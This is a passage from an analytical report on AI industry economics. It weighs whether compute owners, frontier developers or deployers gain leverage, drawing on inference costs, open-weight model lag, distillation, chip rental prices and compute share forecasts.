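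Another objection, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is that spending per task can rise because models are doing larger tasks. Suppose one model does an hour's work for $1 where a person would charge $60, and its successor does ten hours' work for $10 where a person would charge $600. Spending per task has risen tenfold, but the AI still costs one-sixtieth as much as the person. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* counts only a rise in cost relative to the human cost as inference scaling. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models doing larger tasks at a similar relative cost, but it illustrates the argument with invented data.

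Ord's percentages are good evidence about the first reasoning models, but they come from one pair of models made by one company and don't show what share of the progress made in 2026 came from inference. In the AI Security Institute's tests, the newer models used fewer tokens on four of six benchmarks for tasks they could already solve, so some of the progress came from better weights. Epoch AI's objection doesn't change the fact that inference at the frontier is expensive. A buyer who wants an ability when it first appears may have to pay for a great deal of inference, but can get it for less by waiting.

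### Copies, tasks and wages

The number of copies of a model that can run at once is

copies = total inference compute ÷ compute per copy.

If each task needs 100 times more compute, the same chips can finish 1% as many tasks per day. This is true whether a developer keeps the same number of copies of the model running and lets each take 100 times longer, or puts 100 copies on each task and finishes it as fast as before.

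How much work a stock of chips can do also depends on the model. Li and Bye calculated that their projected two years of AI hardware could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. That equals about 33 million to 167 million agents running nonstop, since each works 4.2 times the hours of a 40-hour week. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper and more efficient model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. If every task on the top models needed 100 times more compute, the hardware would do only as much work as 330,000 to 1.7 million of today's agents.

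Suppose a job takes a professional eight hours at $60 an hour, or $480. An agent does it with 10 million tokens, close to what GPT-6 Astra used for a circuit layout, at an average price of $1 per million tokens. The compute costs $10, about 2% of the wage. If the agent needed 100 times as many tokens to do the job well enough, the compute would cost $1,000, more than twice the wage. The two costs are equal at 480 million tokens, 48 times the original number.

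Failures and checking raise both figures. If half of all attempts fail and a person spends $30 worth of time checking each one, an accepted result costs $80 with the small budget and $2,060 with the large one. The business would then pay for the large budget only if it valued speed or could not hire anyone able to do the work.

In the same example, a data centre that processes a trillion tokens a day can complete 100,000 of the small jobs or 1,000 of the large ones, and its owner takes in $1 million either way. The owner loses nothing from the higher compute per task as long as enough customers will pay $1,000 for a large job, and those customers displace the ones who will not pay that much.

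### When developers use the extra inference at deployment

Who gains from inference scaling depends on when the inference happens. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference at deployment, when the model works for users, from inference during training, when a developer uses the model's output to train another model. Developers do both, but they affect leverage in almost opposite ways.

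When the extra compute goes into deployment, a model's weights are worth less to anyone without the chips to run it. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and another $1 billion to run at scale. Someone who steals the weights avoids half the total cost. If running the model costs $10 billion instead, the thief avoids only about 9%. Open-weight models lose some of their value for the same reason, and a deployer that downloads one depends more on the compute owner.

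Ord makes an exception for someone who needs only a few answers, such as a criminal seeking information about biological weapons. That person can afford very heavy inference on one task, so more models may become dangerous in the wrong hands. I infer from the AI Security Institute's results that a thief who already has plenty of chips might also value the best weights more than before.

Inference at deployment also changes the economics of selling AI. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to supply to one more customer, which favours a few large companies with low prices, but heavy inference makes each additional customer expensive to serve. Ord thinks this may leave more room for smaller developers, because size no longer reduces the cost per customer as much. They would still have to rent chips in a market where five companies own most of them. Inference can run in scattered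 data centres, so finding power for it is easier.

Richer users can also buy better results. Ord says that rich and poor people briefly had access to the same AI, until OpenAI began charging ten times as much for the version that used the most inference. Falling costs will eventually bring the same quality to everyone, but a law firm or hedge fund that gets it a year early may take business from its competitors in the meantime.

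Regulators face a related problem because several laws identify powerful models by their training compute. An earlier version of Ord's analysis, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations, below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ if it were run with 10,000 times more inference compute. The rule fails once performance levels off, which often happens long before a 10,000-fold increase.

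Compute owners gain most clearly from this branch, because improving each answer uses more of the compute they rent out. The developer with the best model keeps considerable leverage, since its model produces better results on the same chips. Wealthier deployers gain an advantage over poorer ones.

### When developers use it during training

A developer can instead pay for heavy inference once and train a new model on the results. In mathematics and programming, for example, the developer can have a model generate many solutions, check them automatically and add the best to the new model's training data. If this costs $1 billion and the new model completes 10 billion tasks, the extra cost is 10 cents per task, and users get better answers without paying for long reasoning each time.

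*Iterated amplification and distillation* repeats two steps. Amplification uses extra inference to make a model perform better than it normally would, and distillation trains a model to reproduce that performance with less inference. Each new round starts from the improved model.

DeepMind's 2017 Go program, AlphaGo Zero, is the best-known success. It began with a neural network, initially set at random, that took a board position and produced suggested moves and an estimate of who would win. Two copies played 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, a search procedure ran the network thousands of times to explore how the game might continue, and this found better moves than the network had first suggested. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's moves and the winners of the games. The improved network made the search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

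After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it had beaten that version 100 games to zero. After 40 days and 29 million games, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the older program. Without search, the final network rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Distillation had put professional-level play into the weights, but search during play still added more than 2,000 points.

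Most language tasks have no test of success as clear as winning a game of Go. Ord warns that the method might level off quickly in language models, need a larger model at each step, or take years of engineering. In October 2025 he wrote that nobody had yet seen a laboratory use it successfully on language models. Developers do use parts of it. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of o1, and Epoch AI describes how developers can train smaller models on a frontier model's reasoning. Neither example demonstrates the long series of rounds that made AlphaGo Zero so strong. But developers publish little about how they train their best models, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence that none has succeeded.

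If the method works, the developer gains most because it controls the weights that hold the benefit of the inference. Those weights also become much more worth stealing. Compute owners earn rental income during training, but afterwards each task needs fewer of their chips. Outsiders may know less about what the best models can do, since a developer can complete many rounds before it releases anything.

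### Why cheaper tokens do not settle the matter

AI is getting cheaper very quickly by some measures. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell 13-fold per year. At that rate, the $1,000 job in the wage example would cost $77 a year later. According to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the decline slows from 75-fold per year when a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold per year two years later.

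Buyers do not necessarily spend less when prices fall, because they move to harder tasks and to models that reason for longer. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices and found that the price of a given model fell by about 10% a year and the quality-adjusted price by about 52%. Leaving out benchmarks that may have leaked into training data changes the quality adjustment considerably. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. This per-task result is compatible with Roodman's, because Roodman held the score fixed and looked for the cheapest way to reach it.

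If the price per token falls to a fifth and a task uses ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. Using more tokens per task can also offset growth in the supply of chips. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, but if tokens per task had grown tenfold that year, the world could have run fewer than half as many tasks as before.

A deployer whose work stays the same, such as sorting invoices, can keep the whole saving and will soon have many models to choose from. A deployer that competes on the hardest work it can sell, such as drug design or trading, may have to spend the saving on more inference to keep up with rivals, and it will need its compute supplier as much as before.

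## How long a lead in models lasts

A developer can charge high prices or set conditions only while its customers cannot get an equally good model elsewhere. The forecast that the developer with the best model will gain the advantage therefore depends on its lead lasting. If rivals catch up within months, models become easier to replace than chips, which helps compute owners.

### Time, ability and cost

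A "lead" can mean three things. A *time lead* is how long a follower takes to reach an ability the leader already has. An *ability gap* is the difference in ability between their best models on a given day. A *cost gap* is the difference in what buyers pay for work of the same quality.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between closed and open-weight models using the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open-weight model had come out in the intervening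 29 days.

The ability gap changed faster. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, before it published the weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, a separate measure published by Artificial Analysis, while the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. The best open-weight model had previously been 12 points behind. Moonshot stayed very close to the frontier for a few weeks. Then Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and by early December *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the gap at 11 to 12 points again.

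K3.1 Pro cost half as much per token as Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, both closed models. But Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* counts 150 million output tokens for the whole test, against a median of 87 million for comparable models, so buyers saved less per task than the token price suggests.

Open-weight models can be much cheaper than older closed models of similar ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, cost $6.12. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also Chinese and open-weight, cost $0.28. These list prices include each company's profit, so they don't show how much more efficient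 the cheaper models are.

Closed developers can also cut prices quickly. In July 2026, GLM-5.2 set a new low of $0.32 per task for its level of ability. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed three closed models, from OpenAI, Meta and xAI, at $0.21 to $0.31.

### Current gaps

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months and 8 ECI points behind the best closed one. The four-month figure favors open-weight models, because it counts one as having caught up unless the older closed model is clearly better. If catching up requires a higher score, the average lag is six months.

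Epoch AI's average covers every day, including the long waits between open-weight releases. Raschka measures the lag at release, when followers are closest to the leader. These lags mostly fall between two and six months, such as 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

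There is no clear trend in the overall gap. Epoch AI earlier found that it averaged three months and about 7 ECI points from January 2023 to October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at five points on 1 September and says it "resets every release cycle".

The leading closed developers are closer to one another. On 23 October, Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on the ECI, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. Google had been much further behind in early September, when its newest model scored 157. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above October's leaders. A customer that loses access to one company's models can usually buy a model nearly as good from another.

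### Why the answer depends on the test

Testers have given very different estimates of how far behind the same open-weight model is. The table compares four tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, and GLM-5.2, released in June. The first row comes from an online chart, *How far behind is open-source AI?*. The last row comes from two evaluations by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and an earlier one of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

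| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months behind | 3.4 months behind |
| AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attack on a company network | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | About 8 months | About 6 months |

Part of the difference comes from tests that are too easy. GLM-5.2 answered 98.6% of the problems correctly on one of CAISI's public mathematics tests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 100%, so the test could not measure a large lead. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%.

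PortBench is harder, and developers cannot train for its exact questions. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post analyzing 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. A business with unusual work should probably expect a lag closer to 8–10 months.

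The gap also seems wider on long tasks. AISI's simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the results from its short tasks, because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

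Hacking tests are also hard to interpret because Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before publishing its weights, as Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A low score could reflect Moonshot's caution as well as its technical ability. Caution is less likely to explain the results of the older Kimi K3, which helped with attacks without objecting but still performed "significantly below" the newest closed models in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

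All these comparisons use released models. If Anthropic had Fable 5.1 working three months before it sold access, Moonshot was about five months behind Anthropic, rather than 64 days, when it published K3.1 Pro's weights. Raschka and Epoch AI warn that unreleased models may make the true gap larger.

### Efficiency gains help leaders and followers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how followers can keep catching up without ever overtaking. Chips do more computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms need less computation to train a model of a given quality. Together these improvements raise *compute efficiency*, the performance a developer gets per dollar spent on training compute. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold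 per year.

As efficiency rises, more organisations can afford to train a model with a given ability (the *access effect*), and any fixed budget buys a better model (the *performance effect*). The organisation with the largest budget still gets the best model, so it reaches new abilities first.

Suppose training a model with some ability, such as finding serious flaws in bank software, costs $1 billion today, and the cost falls by three quarters each year. A large developer can spend $1 billion on training, a medium-sized company $63 million and a university laboratory $1 million.

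| Year | Cost of training a model with this ability | Who can afford it | What the large developer's $1 billion buys, at year-0 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | Large developer | $1 billion of training |
| 1 | $250 million | Large developer | $4 billion |
| 2 | $63 million | Medium-sized company too | $16 billion |
| 5 | $1 million | University laboratory too | About $1 trillion |

The medium-sized company gets the ability after two years, but by then the large developer can train a model that would originally have cost $16 billion. In general, if the leader's budget is *R* times the follower's and efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year,

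time lead in years = ln *R* ÷ ln *g*.

If the large developer's training budget is 16 times the medium-sized company's and efficiency improves fourfold a year, the large developer's time lead is ln 16 ÷ ln 4, or two years. If efficiency improved 16-fold a year, the lead would fall to one year, but the large developer's budget would still buy 16 times as much training. Faster progress in efficiency therefore shortens the time lead without necessarily closing the gap in ability.

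The basic argument assumes constant budgets and equal access to new methods. Pilz and colleagues relax both assumptions, which mostly favours leaders because they have increased their spending fastest and now keep many methods secret. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Followers catch up more fully where extra performance stops being useful. For example, software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget adds almost no useful performance.

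Followers have caught up faster than this formula predicts. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI in August 2025. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with about one-eleventh of the training compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. At a fourfold annual gain, efficiency alone would take 21 months to make up that difference in compute. Epoch AI labels its training-compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and efficiency may improve faster for language models than for image classifiers, but Moonshot probably also had help beyond general efficiency gains.

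### How followers catch up

Publication is the most open way for methods to spread between developers. In 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms, but in 2023 it disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues wrote that new methods now spread mainly through employees who change companies. A researcher who moves to another developer knows which ideas worked and, perhaps more usefully, which expensive ones failed.

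Companies also discover the same ideas independently, because they read the same older research, use similar chips and face the same problems. When one developer demonstrates a new ability, its rivals learn that it is possible and can more easily justify spending money on looking for a way to build it.

In *distillation*, a follower sends the leader's model many questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model on the rest. This lets it skip much of the trial and error that produced the leader's ability. But it does not get the weights, and it can copy only what appears in the answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this limit may explain K3's weakness at difficult hacking tasks. Closed models often refuse such requests, so a follower would find fewer good answers to copy.

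How much Chinese developers owe to distillation is disputed. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the commentator 佘 (2026) describes a campaign against distillation in autumn 2026, when three American security agencies acted and OpenAI published its first report on countermeasures. Chinese developers released no flagship models for about two months, which critics took as proof that they depended on distillation. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro, which 佘 presents as a counterexample. Moonshot attributes K3's performance to original changes in the model's architecture and training methods.

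Neither side's evidence is strong. Two months is a short gap between flagship models, especially for companies with limited access to advanced chips. But Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3, mainly by adding much more reinforcement learning, and K3 came out before the campaign. If K3 had learned anything from American models, K3.1 Pro would have inherited it. Original architecture doesn't rule out distillation either, because a company can invent a better architecture and still train the model on a rival model's answers.

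The most direct way to catch up with the leader is to steal its model's weights. The thief gets the model immediately, however long it took to develop. But the thief can learn only part of how to build the next model from the weights, and so could soon fall behind again.

Withholding a model from the public closes some of these routes. Rivals cannot query the model to distil it, and they may not even know what it can do. The developer can also keep its methods unpublished, although it could do that with a released model too. Employees can still leave, other companies can still make the same discovery, and thieves can still take the weights, although a model kept on fewer machines may be easier to guard.

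Leaders may also learn from user feedback that most followers lack. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that closed developers could use this feedback to keep training their models. A developer with more customers would then get more of it, and rivals could not obtain it by reading papers or hiring staff.

### What the length of a lead does to leverage

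Suppose an insurer earns $2 million a month from a tool that runs on one developer's model, and switching to another model takes a month. If an equally good model is already on sale, losing access to the first costs the insurer $2 million. If no other model is good enough and rivals are six months behind, the insurer loses seven months of income, or $14 million. If rivals are three years behind, it loses $74 million. The developer loses the same monthly fee in every case, so its leverage grows with its lead.

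A developer with a short lead has little leverage over customers whose work stays the same. Mozilla, which promotes open-source AI, estimates that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they can complete. That is a factor of 1.74 in task length, so if the best closed model can handle tasks that take a person 12 hours, the best open-weight model can handle tasks of about 7 hours. A business whose tasks take two hours can use either. When Moonshot priced K3 well below its American rivals' models, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) asked how long the American companies could keep charging premium prices.

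A short lead also strengthens compute owners, because developers with interchangeable models have to compete for scarce chips. Deployers of open-weight models need many chips too. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, so just loading it at one byte per parameter would take the memory of 35 H100s.

But a developer can repeatedly renew a short lead. Interconnects describes open-weight developers as being in "perpetual catch-up", because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Pilz and colleagues expect small differences in performance to bring outsized rewards in trading, law and other fields where success means beating an opponent. Customers in those fields still depend on frontier models, though they can choose among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google while those companies stay within a few months of one another.

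The lead gives defenders against hackers time to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. AISI estimated from its tests that the lead was four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. That is enough time to repair many known flaws, but probably too little to replace an old computer system in a hospital or power company.

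A developer with a lead of several years would have far more power. It could choose which companies and governments received an ability that nobody else could supply, and customers might have to accept its conditions because waiting for a rival would harm them too much. It could also use the time to build its model into customers' software and routines, making them reluctant to leave even after rivals caught up. No current measurement of released models shows a lead that long, though automated AI research could produce one if it helped the leader more than its followers.

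## The argument that compute owners will hold the advantage

When several developers sell similar models within a few months of one another, chips may be harder to get than a good model. The argument that compute owners will hold the advantage starts from this possibility and has four premises:

1. What an actor can do with AI depends on how much inference it can run.
2. Good models are available to many actors.
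3. Compute is scarce, and adding more takes a long time.
4. Owners can redirect their compute to their own work or to another tenant.

If all four premises are true, an owner can get a good model much more easily than a developer or deployer can get chips. The owner could then raise rents, set conditions or keep the chips for itself. The first two premises have some support, because extra inference improves results on many tasks and open-weight models usually trail closed ones by only a few months. It is less clear whether compute will stay scarce or whether owners are free to redirect it.

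### Who makes the argument

The best-known version of this argument concerns countries. Lennart Heim, who then led compute research at RAND, an American policy research organisation, predicted in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that Chinese models would probably match American ones in 2025. He thought this mattered less than the American lead in chips. He pointed out that even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. A country with fewer chips can therefore match a frontier model and still be unable to run AI throughout its economy, or to try as many research ideas and support as many AI companies as a country with more chips.

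RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that the United States has 77% of total compute capacity and China has 12%. Heim wrote that this advantage, "if leveraged strategically, will play an extraordinary role" in economic transformation and technological leadership. The condition matters because American companies own the chips separately and mostly use them for their own purposes.

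Reasoning models strengthened the case. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a podcast conversation with Heim, the host Jordan Schneider argued that a country needs far more chips to get the same use from a model that thinks for ten minutes or an hour before answering. In *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), Hazy Research, a Stanford University group, describes the contest as moving from training the biggest model to "Who can run these models everywhere, all the time?" But the group also thinks a country will lose if it neglects the efficiency of its models and chips.

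*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), makes a similar case for companies. It cites a report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. That is good evidence that developers need compute, but because OpenAI rents nearly all its compute, the figure is little evidence about whether *owning* compute gives an advantage.

Some uses of AI also depend heavily on things other than chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, America's compute advantage carries over to its models, but China will probably do best at applications because it already leads in most advanced manufacturing and in building infrastructure.

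### Estimating supply and demand

In May 2026 Sevilla estimated how many tokens the newest chips could produce, to find out whether compute was becoming scarcer. The estimate assumes that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips run one open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. At the end of 2025 there were about 3.4 million of these chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute.

A model handles a request in two stages. It reads the whole input at once, and the chips' arithmetic speed mostly determines how long this takes. Then it writes the answer one token at a time, and the main delay is fetching the model's weights and the stored input from memory. Operators can overlap the two kinds of work, so the slower one sets the pace. For a rack of 72 GB200s serving *B* users at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, Sevilla gets

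time per batch in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5*B* (arithmetic) and 869 + 0.5*B* (memory).

The two are equal at 869 users. With fewer users, the rack spends much of its time fetching weights and does too little work with them. Adding users beyond 869 doesn't raise its total output. At that point, the formula gives about 670,000 output tokens per second. Real chips are slower, so Sevilla fitted a more detailed version to 111 test runs on actual hardware, which reduced the estimate to about 400,000. Adding up all the racks gives the world totals below.

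| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Typical use | Possible output (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | General questions | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | Coding agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | Long coding sessions | 500 million |

Sevilla estimates that this capacity grows 3.4-fold a year. Demand seems to grow about tenfold a year, judging by the number of tokens Google processes and an estimate for all providers. Sevilla also calculates that software engineers who use AI daily would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second if they all used it as heavily as Meta's staff do, or as heavily as Apple allows some of its engineers to.

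The upper figure is eight times what the chips could supply for long coding sessions, but a fifth of what they could supply for short requests. Even that fivefold surplus would disappear in about 18 months if demand grew tenfold a year and supply grew 3.4-fold (ln 5 ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 1.5 years).

The growth rate for demand is the weakest part of the estimate. Outsiders don't know whether the extra tokens came from large models or small ones. Part of the growth may also have come from falling prices, and customers would not necessarily have bought ten times as much at the old price. More efficient models add to the uncertainty because they make new uses worthwhile but also let small models replace large ones. Sevilla expects a shortage to raise the price of the best models while ordinary users move to smaller ones.

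There was some shortage of compute in early 2026. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes how Anthropic made its subscribers' usage allowances run out faster during busy hours. Chip factories were also struggling to meet demand. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. In August Nvidia indicated that supply could fall about $100 billion short of demand the following year, according to *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia benefits if customers believe this, because customers who expect a shortage order earlier.

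### What rental prices show

Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year. Prices rose in the autumn too, and Parekh reports a 48% increase since late August for Nvidia's B200. Token prices, meanwhile, fell. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. For most of the year, then, developers paid compute owners more for each chip while earning less for each token, as the compute-owner argument predicts.

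In November, chip rents began to fall. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 (Cailianshe) relayed a report of drops of up to 40%, the steepest being for multi-year leases, in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). Elon Musk replied to reports of SpaceX's price cuts that its average rental price was rising and that only deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer had become cheaper, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026).

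| What the tenant rents | Change in price | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of Nvidia's most advanced chips, multi-year leases | Down 30–40% | A few weeks before 1 December | 财联社 |
| Nvidia Blackwell chips, small SpaceX clusters | Down 20–35% | Late November | Parekh |
| Nvidia B300, index of actual deals | Down 24% | Since mid-October | Parekh |
| Nvidia H200, same index | Down 16% | Since early November | Parekh |
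| Nvidia B200, same index | Down about 9% | Since early November | Parekh |
| Some tightly connected SpaceX clusters | Up, according to Musk | Late November | EconoTimes |

One cause was a new American rule that stops Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which may send some of those chips to the United States. 财联社 also mentions higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres, which reduced demand for chips. Parekh cites a JPMorgan forecast that shipments of new AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, which would add to supply. Brokers told the technology news site The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out leased servers they no longer needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

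Talk of a glut seems premature. A rent that rises 48% and then falls 9% is still 35% higher than at the start. Prices for multi-year leases have fallen more, but they depend mostly on what people expect future rents to be. Suppose a tenant expects a chip to rent for $100 a day for the next three years and agrees to a three-year lease at that price. If the tenant then comes to expect rents of $60 in the second year and $40 in the third, the fair price of the lease falls by a third, even though chips are just as scarce today.

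Rental prices for the same chip can also differ depending on how they are measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of actual deals put the older H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. If construction runs late, chips can pile up unsold while working data centres remain hard to find. That could explain why small batches of chips became cheaper while some large, tightly connected clusters became more expensive.

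Rent also doesn't show how long a tenant would need to replace its supplier. Anthropic could find 5,000 chips quickly in a market like November's, but it would learn very little from their price about finding several hundred thousand in one place.

### Could two developers use most of the world's compute?

OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI asked what would happen if their combined compute quadrupled every year while the world's total tripled. Their share would then grow by a third each year:

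share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*.

This gives 36% after two years, 63% after four and 84% after five, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80%. If the two started at 15%, they would reach 63% after five years. Epoch AI calls the example naive, but recent spending fits it fairly well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, from November 2026, puts growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. A dollar has historically bought about 30% more computing power each year, so threefold growth in spending would mean nearly fourfold growth in compute. Rising rents in 2026 probably made the real increase smaller.

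Similarly, AI 2027's earlier *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, projected that the leading developer's compute would grow 40-fold by December 2027. This would combine about a tenfold increase in the world's supply and a fourfold increase in the developer's share of it.

If these two companies held a larger share, owners would depend on two very large tenants that would be hard to replace. But the developers would have little room left to outbid other users, and could grow only as fast as the world adds chips. Epoch AI calculates that continuing to quadruple their compute would require global investment in AI infrastructure to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. At that point, chipmakers and compute owners could become much more powerful.

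Money does not seem to be the immediate limit. In August, Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing an expansion that Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for Google's TPU chips and $15.2 billion for five data centre sites. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on $24 billion of debt that Broadcom supports, but demanded 8.5% on $4.5 billion without that support. On $24 billion, the difference would be $660 million a year, though the rates differ partly because the debt without Broadcom's support is also repaid last.

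The Information, by contrast, called capital rather than compute the main bottleneck in an article introducing a panel on AI financing. A gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and smaller compute owners find it much harder to borrow on that scale than a developer backed by Google and Broadcom. Epoch AI's study also predates the November fall in rents. The chips are collateral for the loans, so lenders may become more cautious if the chips earn less.

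### Companies with chips but weaker models

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI used. In mid-2025, outside estimates put about half of Meta's compute in frontier AI and half in the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Meta then gave its AI laboratory priority and began renting more chips from other companies. It could evidently redirect compute, but this did not give it a leading model. In 2026 it still relied on Google's Gemini for some of its work, and in May Epoch AI described it as spending heavily to catch up.

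Meta's laboratory probably used slightly less compute than Anthropic, and the ranges of the two estimates overlap, so the difference was too small to explain much of the gap between their models. Training a better model also takes time, and Meta has since moved some of its work from Gemini to its own newer model. Its experience shows that a company with many chips can trail for a year or more, though it could still catch up.

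During 2026, SpaceX rented a large part of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, even though its own AI division had used only about half as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Musk told staff the most important thing is how much money each chip earns. He reportedly added that companies unable to cover the cost of their chips could go bankrupt or end up renting them out. Anthropic's rent of $3.1 billion a month suggests that SpaceX expected to earn less than that by using the chips for Grok, and that Anthropic expected to earn more by using them for Claude.

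SpaceX could not run Claude itself without Anthropic's agreement, though it could run an open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been a reasonable substitute in October, but it sold for half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5. If a chip produced the same number of tokens with either model, it would earn half as much with Kimi. The value of each token therefore matters a great deal, as does the amount of inference an actor can run. Although anyone can buy answers from good models, a compute owner needs the developer's agreement to run the most valuable ones and sell their output.

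### A strong developer short of chips

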